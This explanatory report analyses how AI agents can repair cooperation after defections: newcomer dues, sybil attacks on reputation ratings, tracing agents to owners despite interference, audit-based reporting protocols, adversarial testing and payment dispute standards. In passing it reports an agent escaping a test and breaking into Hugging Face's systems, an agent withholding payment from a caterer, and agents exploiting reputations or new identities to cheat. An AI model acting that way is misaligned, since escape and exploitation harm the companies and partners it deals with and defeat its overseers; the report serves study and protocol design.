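The average payoff per round is then 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the loss is about 5%. Starting newcomers on small deals would waste more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

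In the running example, B cannot tell an honest newcomer from a defector with a new name, so it has to treat both as recent defectors. At δ = 0.9, a returning defector loses 2.7 points from one round of penance, which is more than the 2 it gained by defecting. An honest newcomer loses 3 points in its first round, although it has done nothing wrong.

People already impose such dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and that people who trade cards for the game *Magic* expect a trader without a reputation to send their cards first.

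An entry fee could replace dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich operator may exclude a poor one. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can get only once for each market. With a blind signature, the issuer can check that a person has had no earlier certificate for that market without learning which name the person will use. Honest newcomers then owe no dues and keep their privacy.

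### Cashing in a good reputation

Dues that deter a small defection may not deter a large one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation brings it more business. As its reputation improves, the agent has more to lose by cheating, but customers also trust it with larger sums that it could steal. At some point the agent may do better to take the money and start again. In the running example, A loses 18 points at δ = 0.9 if a partner bans it permanently, so even that penalty would not stop it from cheating on a deal where cheating gains 20.

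Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that grows with the amount of business an agent handles. This makes theft less attractive, but it also makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort the agent puts in. Honest agents with little capital would have to turn down large deals.

An exploiter can also use extra identities to build a false reputation. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent registers many identities that vouch for each other, and an agent checking references mistakes them for independent customers. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* describes a milder form on eBay, where sellers could build good ratings by buying before they started selling. Its model predicts that sellers with worse records are more likely to leave, perhaps to return under a new name. The eBay data were broadly consistent with the model's predictions.

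Some current reputation systems for AI agents are easy to manipulate. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries where agents record identities and ratings. Its registries have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements in which one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments instead. A provider's rating depends on how its payment history connects to providers the buyer already trusts, so a group of fake customers that pay only each other has little effect. The study used data on 66 million agent payments, worth $6.1 million in total, and simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method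 based on similar customers. But the average payment was only about nine cents, so even 20% may be a small sum compared with what a trusted agent could steal. A new honest provider with no connection to the buyer's network would also struggle to get a rating.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

A name is harder to abandon if other agents can find out who is behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes requiring every agent to register under a verified person or company. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, tested a method for unregistered agents. It relies on the records of companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which host the models many agents run on and record every request under a customer's account.

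An authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference number, in something the agent will read. The investigator then asks the model companies to search their records from around that time. If the signal appears, the company knows which account was running the agent.

When operators did not interfere, the search recovered every reference number that had reached the model. An operator that wants to hide can alter these numbers before they reach the model, so Chocron and colleagues also tested combinations of less obvious signals, such as the topic and style of a message. The table shows results with five signals per case.

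| Agent's activity | Found without interference | Found after targeted interference | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low rate of false matches matters when many agents are active. At 1.5%, a search covering 1,000 unrelated conversations would implicate 15 of them. With nine signals and a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2%, but the method then found only 79% of the marked conversations, even without interference. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate. They would limit searches to authorised parties and keep unrelated records inside the model company.

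Tracing an agent to an account depends on the model company's cooperation and does not cover agents whose models run entirely on their owners' computers. It can make it harder for some exploiters to escape a debt, but one operator may have several accounts, so it cannot guarantee that an apparent newcomer is new. It also does not reveal whether the owner intended the harm. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack but could not tell from the traffic who was responsible. That became clear only when its investigation was connected with OpenAI's.

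### Judging by outcome or by intention

A deliberate breach falls between honest error and exploitation if the agent fully compensates its partner. For example, agent A might promise computing time to agent B, then sell it to another buyer for 10 points and pay B the 3 points that B lost.

An agent can also be careless. An agent that misreads a deadline because it never checked the time zone did not intend to be late, but it could easily have avoided the mistake.

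Both cases are simple when judged by outcome. The first breach did no harm once A had paid, and the careless agent owes B for any loss its lateness caused. Nobody has to work out what an agent wanted, which is a great advantage when its reasoning may be missing or misleading. Judging by outcome is also harder to manipulate, since an agent can't reduce its debt by remaining ignorant. Friedman and Resnick likewise argue that players who defect by mistake have to be punished, because otherwise others would defect deliberately and claim it was a mistake.

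The argument for considering intention is that B has to decide what to do next as well as what A owes. An accident is weak evidence about A's future behaviour, but an agent that sold B's computing time once will probably do so again when it gets another good offer. B may have made promises of its own that depended on A, and 3 points may not cover the damage to B's other relationships. Intention also affects deterrence, because exploiters choose moments when B is unlikely to notice, while accidents happen at any time. A penalty that makes the average defection unprofitable can therefore be too small to deter a deliberate one.

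These arguments support using outcomes to set the payment and intentions to decide whether to keep cooperating. In the case of the paid breach, A should ask B to release it from the agreement before taking the other offer. B can then name losses that A does not know about, although B may also demand a share of A's profit. A withdrawal fee agreed in advance avoids that bargaining and lets A leave without breaking the agreement. If A does not ask and has no agreed right to withdraw, B should treat the breach as deliberate even if A pays in full.

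When A may be careless, B can use the first mistake to help judge whether a later one is deliberate. B collects its 3 points, tells A about the time zone and keeps cooperating. If A could correct the setting with almost no effort but is late again for the same reason, B can treat the second delay as a choice.

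## Running a complete protocol on worked cases and testing it

Suppose that agent A supplies agent B with a dataset by noon each day. A late or faulty dataset counts as a defection, which gains A 2 points and loses B 3. The agents adopt these rules, with δ = 0.9:

1. Terms. Each operator names an account that pays for its agent's failures, whatever caused them. Software that neither agent controls keeps the log, collects payments and chooses which reports to audit.
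2. Response. B keeps cooperating while the software settles the payment.
3. Report. If A reports an error before B has noticed it, A pays 2.5 points, states the cause and supplies the correct data.
4. Audit. The software picks a quarter of reports at random. If the audit finds a report false, A pays another 15 points to a third party.
5. Silence. If B notices a defection that A did not report, A pays 3 points in compensation and does one round of penance, which costs it 3 more.
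6. Ending. B leaves if A's record makes exploitation so likely that a new partner would be worth more. Defections with one proven cause count as one.

Assume that B notices half of unreported defections, and that audits catch 80% of false reports and wrongly reject 5% of honest ones.

### The four cases

In the first two cases A's server access has expired. In the other two A has sold its computing time to someone else.

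| What A does | Calculation | Expected cost | Result after the gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an error at once | 2.5 + 25% × 5% × 15 | 2.69 | −0.69 |
| Keeps an error silent | 50% × (3 + 3) | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Defects deliberately and stays silent | 50% × (3 + 3) | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Defects deliberately and reports an error | 2.5 + 25% × 80% × 15 | 5.50 | −3.50 |

An honest agent does 0.31 points better by reporting than by staying silent, and both deliberate options lose more than the 2 points they gain. If an accident earns A nothing, the honest agent's values in the last column are 2 points lower, but the advantage of reporting is the same.

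If a reported error required full compensation, A would lose 3.19 points by reporting it and 3 by staying silent, so it would stay silent instead. But the discount also gives A less reason to be careful. A would give up at most 0.10 points a round for the check that cuts slips from 20% to 5% of rounds, compared with 0.15 under full compensation.

B loses half a point on average whether A reports or not. If A stays silent, B loses 3 points when it notices nothing and gains 2 when it collects compensation and penance. B still benefits from a report because it learns of the faulty data before building on it. Because B gains points from each silent defection it catches, the protocol has to use the shared log to determine whether one took place.

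The audit must also be fairly accurate, because honest agents stop reporting if it rejects more than 13% of their reports. If an auditor rejected every report it could not reproduce in one attempt, the loss from honest reporting would rise to 3.70 points with Luan and colleagues' complete reruns, or 3.21 with their replays.

A loses points for a report immediately, while the penalty for silence comes later and so carries less weight. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 3 points counts as 2.70 if it comes one round later and 2.43 if it comes two rounds later, which is less than A loses by reporting. The penalty for silence should therefore grow by a ninth for every round that A says nothing.

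### Where the protocol breaks

The results depend most on how many unreported defections B notices.

| Share noticed | Cost of silence | Honest agent after an error | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | stays silent | defects and gains 0.8 each time |
| 40% | 2.4 | stays silent | does not gain |
| 50% | 3.0 | reports | does not gain |
| 80% | 4.8 | reports | does not gain |

Deliberate defection becomes advantageous when B's detection rate falls below a third. Honest agents stop reporting earlier, when the rate falls to about 45%, so a designer who looks only for exploitation could miss the point at which the protocol begins to fail.

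Between those two rates, lowering the charge for reporting is enough. If B notices 40%, the charge must be below 2.21 points. False reports are still unprofitable, since a false claimant loses 3 points on average from the audit alone. If B notices less than a third, the penalty for silence has to rise. At 20%, the penalty must exceed 13.4 points to keep honest agents reporting when the charge is 2.5. A would leave rather than accept a penalty above 18 points, so without a deposit, the 2.5-point charge works only if B notices at least 15%.

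A also has to value the future enough to pay. Without deposits, honest agents stop reporting when δ falls below about 0.72, and exploiters gain from defecting when δ is below two thirds, because A then loses too little by leaving.

An average noticing rate can hide a kind of defection that B rarely notices. Suppose B notices 90% of defections on large deliveries and 10% on small ones. If the two are equally common, the average is 50%, but if A knows about the difference, it can defect only on small deliveries. If these defections also gain 2 points, A keeps an average of 1.4 points from each. B should inspect enough deliveries of every kind and choose them unpredictably.

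### How to test a protocol

These calculations assume that agents choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Language models may not, so a designer should also run the protocol with the models that will use it.

The tester should cause the honest errors, to know for certain which defections were accidental. Ordinary software can reverse a random share of moves, show one agent the wrong move, cut off a tool or give the two agents different versions of a deadline. Some faults should cause several defections in a row, to test whether the protocol counts them as one.

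Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, describe a payment system that holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. They plan to test it on thousands of purchases with injected faults, such as a crash between delivery and payment, a network outage, and a refund due from an empty account. In one of their certification cases, the seller's system completes an order but the confirmation gets lost. The software passes if it looks up the order and takes the payment exactly once, without ordering again. The plan covers software and timing failures but not agents that lie about them, and the August 2026 draft reports no results.

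A test of repair also needs an adversary that knows the rules and looks for the most profitable way to break them. For rules as simple as those above, a program can calculate the best response exactly. For more complicated rules, the tester can train an agent against the protocol or have a strong language model search for weaknesses. The adversary should be able to play either side, time its defections, make false accusations and return under a new name. A profitable attack may exist even if the adversary finds none, so the tester should report how thorough the search was.

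*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol with ten test cases that any compatible software must handle correctly, including a frivolous complaint and one that arrives too late. Fixed cases like these catch programming mistakes, but they are not enough, because an adversary can combine moves that nobody listed.

Different models should play each other, because two copies of the same model may misread a term in the same way and never discover the problem. The apology study paired each model with a copy of itself. If six models each play both buyer and supplier, there are 36 pairings, and only six match a model with itself.

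The runs also have to be long. An agent that errs in 5% of rounds has a 60% chance of making no error in ten rounds. The protocol above rejects only 1.25% of honest reports, so a tester would need about 800 honest reports, or 16,000 rounds of supplying, to see ten wrongful rejections. The tester can divide those rounds among many pairs, but some pairs should play hundreds of rounds to show how the protocol handles a long record. Agents should not know when the game will end, except in separate runs that test for defection in the last round.

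Finally, the tester should repeat the runs without the protocol, and then with one rule removed at a time. If removing the audits changes nothing even against the adversary, the audits may not be worth running.

### What to measure

Four measures cover both honest agents and exploiters:

- Relationships lost to honest error: the share of pairs that stop cooperating for good although neither agent defected on purpose.
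- The adversary's gain: what the best adversary earns, minus what it would have earned by cooperating under the same protocol.
- Cost per honest error: the points a pair loses compared with a run without errors, including the cost of audits, divided by the number of errors.
- Rounds until cooperation resumes: the number of rounds from a defection to the next round in which both agents cooperate.

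The table applies them to a single defection at δ = 0.9. For the protocol above, it assumes that A reports honest errors and that the adversary stays silent.

| Measure | Always forgive | End at the first defection | Protocol above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships lost after an honest error | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversary's gain | +2 | −16 | −1 |
| Cost per honest error | 1 | 37 | 1.19, plus audits |
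| Rounds until cooperation resumes | 1 | never | 1 |

Always forgiving gives the best result on three of the four measures but is useless against an exploiter, so a tester should report all four together. The tester should also report the share of pairs that never resumed cooperation, because an average repair time that left those pairs out would make a protocol that ends many relationships look quick.

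Small differences between protocols take many pairs to detect. A tester needs about 600 pairs under each protocol to distinguish reliably between one that loses 5% of relationships and one that loses 2%.

Stone proposes different measures for a 90-day pilot. The designers would review the system if it settled fewer than 60% of disputes automatically by day 60, and raise the minimum filing fee if more than 2% of complaints were frivolous. These measures track whether the system can handle its caseload, but not whether the parties traded again afterwards.

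### What existing standards offer

A designer can build some of this protocol from existing standards for agent communication and payment, though the communication standards help least. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents on different systems find and work with each other. According to Ye and Tan, both standards connect systems but don't limit what an agent may consume. Their framework adds such limits but provides no way to recover once a contract is "violated".

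Payment standards provide more support for agreeing on terms. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a user signs limits on what an agent may buy, and the agent signs each purchase it makes within them. The merchant's software must check the purchase against those limits using ordinary code, not a language model. The Universal Commerce Protocol lets a shop attach a return policy to particular items at checkout. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes another open standard, which records the terms an agent accepted and stops riskier choices until a person approves them.

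Signed records can then show what the parties agreed. AP2 combines the user's and agent's signatures with receipts from the merchant and payment processor, as evidence of what each party saw. But its specification does not cover how to resolve a dispute with that evidence, or how one shopping agent can pass its authority to another. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the records do not help when an agent buys something its user did not approve. The evidence may also not reach the party that needs it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

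x402, a standard for paying for web requests with digital currency, has an optional extension for signed records. In x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, a server signs its price before payment and a receipt after a successful response. The receipt gives the address requested, the payer and the time, but nothing about the content, so it would look the same if A had sent B last week's data. A failed request produces no receipt at all.

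Refunds are harder to arrange. x402's *Payment Schemes* describes three ways to pay: a fixed price, a charge for actual use up to a maximum, and many small payments settled together. Mohammadkhani and colleagues note that nobody can reverse a fixed-price payment. In May 2026 the x402 project accepted a fourth scheme, which can hold the money in escrow. An operator can release the money to the seller or return it to the buyer, who can also reclaim it if the hold expires. When a maintainer asked during the review how a buyer could claim a refund, A1igator (2026), in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, replied that this depends on the operator and proposed a separate extension to tell buyers how to deal with each operator.

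Coinbase's *payment sessions* let a seller collect, cancel or refund an agent's payment, with a deadline for each stage. When a deadline passes, the system blocks the late action but leaves the payment in its current state, so somebody still has to cancel it. An agent should not assume that an expired hold has returned its money.

Escrow stops a buyer from withholding the last payment after delivery, the way GPT-5.6 Sol did with the caterer. The remaining risk is that the operator pays a seller who has not delivered. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design, a signed record shows who vouched for the delivery, but it doesn't prove that the delivery took place.

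Other standards report refunds but don't help an agent obtain one. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability*, a business sends signed updates that list deliveries, refunds, returns and disputes. It defines only one operation for the buyer's software, reading the order, and points to the merchant's website for returns. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* also sends updates about shipping, delivery and refunds. *Categorical Refund Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) proposes signed receipts that mark a refund as full, partial or rejected. None of the seven required fields gives the reason for the refund, and the draft expired on 1 December 2026.

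### A proposed standard for disputes

Stone's proposal is the only one of these with a full procedure for disputes. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and is not an approved standard. An agent can flag a problem, but only its owner can file a complaint. For deals of up to $1,000, the money stays on hold while a panel of AI arbitrators decides whether to release it, refund it or split it. Larger disputes go to human arbitrators.

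In the draft's example of an honest error, a buyer's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon, because its instructions did not name the state. The agent flags the mistake and the buyer files a complaint. The panel returns $175 to the buyer and gives the hotel $75. The buyer also forfeits half of the $25 filing fee, so the error costs the buyer $87.50 in total.

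This outcome puts most of the loss on the wrong party. The hotel supplied the booking the agent ordered, yet it loses 70% of the price. Under the rules at the start of this section, the buyer's operator would pay for its agent's mistake. The agent's owner also gains nothing when the agent reports an error promptly, because the charge under the draft is no lower for a reported error.

The filing fee is too low to stop many false complaints. For deals between $10 and $1,000, it is 10% of the price. A buyer can recover the full price if a false complaint succeeds and loses only the fee if it fails, so false complaints are profitable on average when more than one in eleven succeeds. Limiting how often each owner may file reduces the damage but does not remove the incentive. The draft also contradicts itself about what happens when arbitrators miss their deadline. Under its table of settings,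 the buyer gets a refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel.

Agents could add most of the missing steps themselves, using features that these standards already have.

| Missing step | How agents could add it |
|---|---|
| Stating the cause of a failure | The supplier adds the cause to its signed order updates, which accept any label |
| Charging less for a reported error | The parties attach both prices to the order as a policy |
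| Auditing a random share of reports | The method that picks arbitrators at random, in a way anyone can verify, also picks reports |
| Judging a partner from its record | The agents keep their own count of defections, since Stone's first version logs reputation but does not use it |
| Doing penance | The supplier accepts the next order at a price of zero |

The last two are the hardest to add, because these standards treat each purchase separately. An order priced at zero looks like a gift unless something links it to the failed delivery. The agents therefore need a shared record of the whole relationship that shows what each still owes and when they return to ordinary terms.
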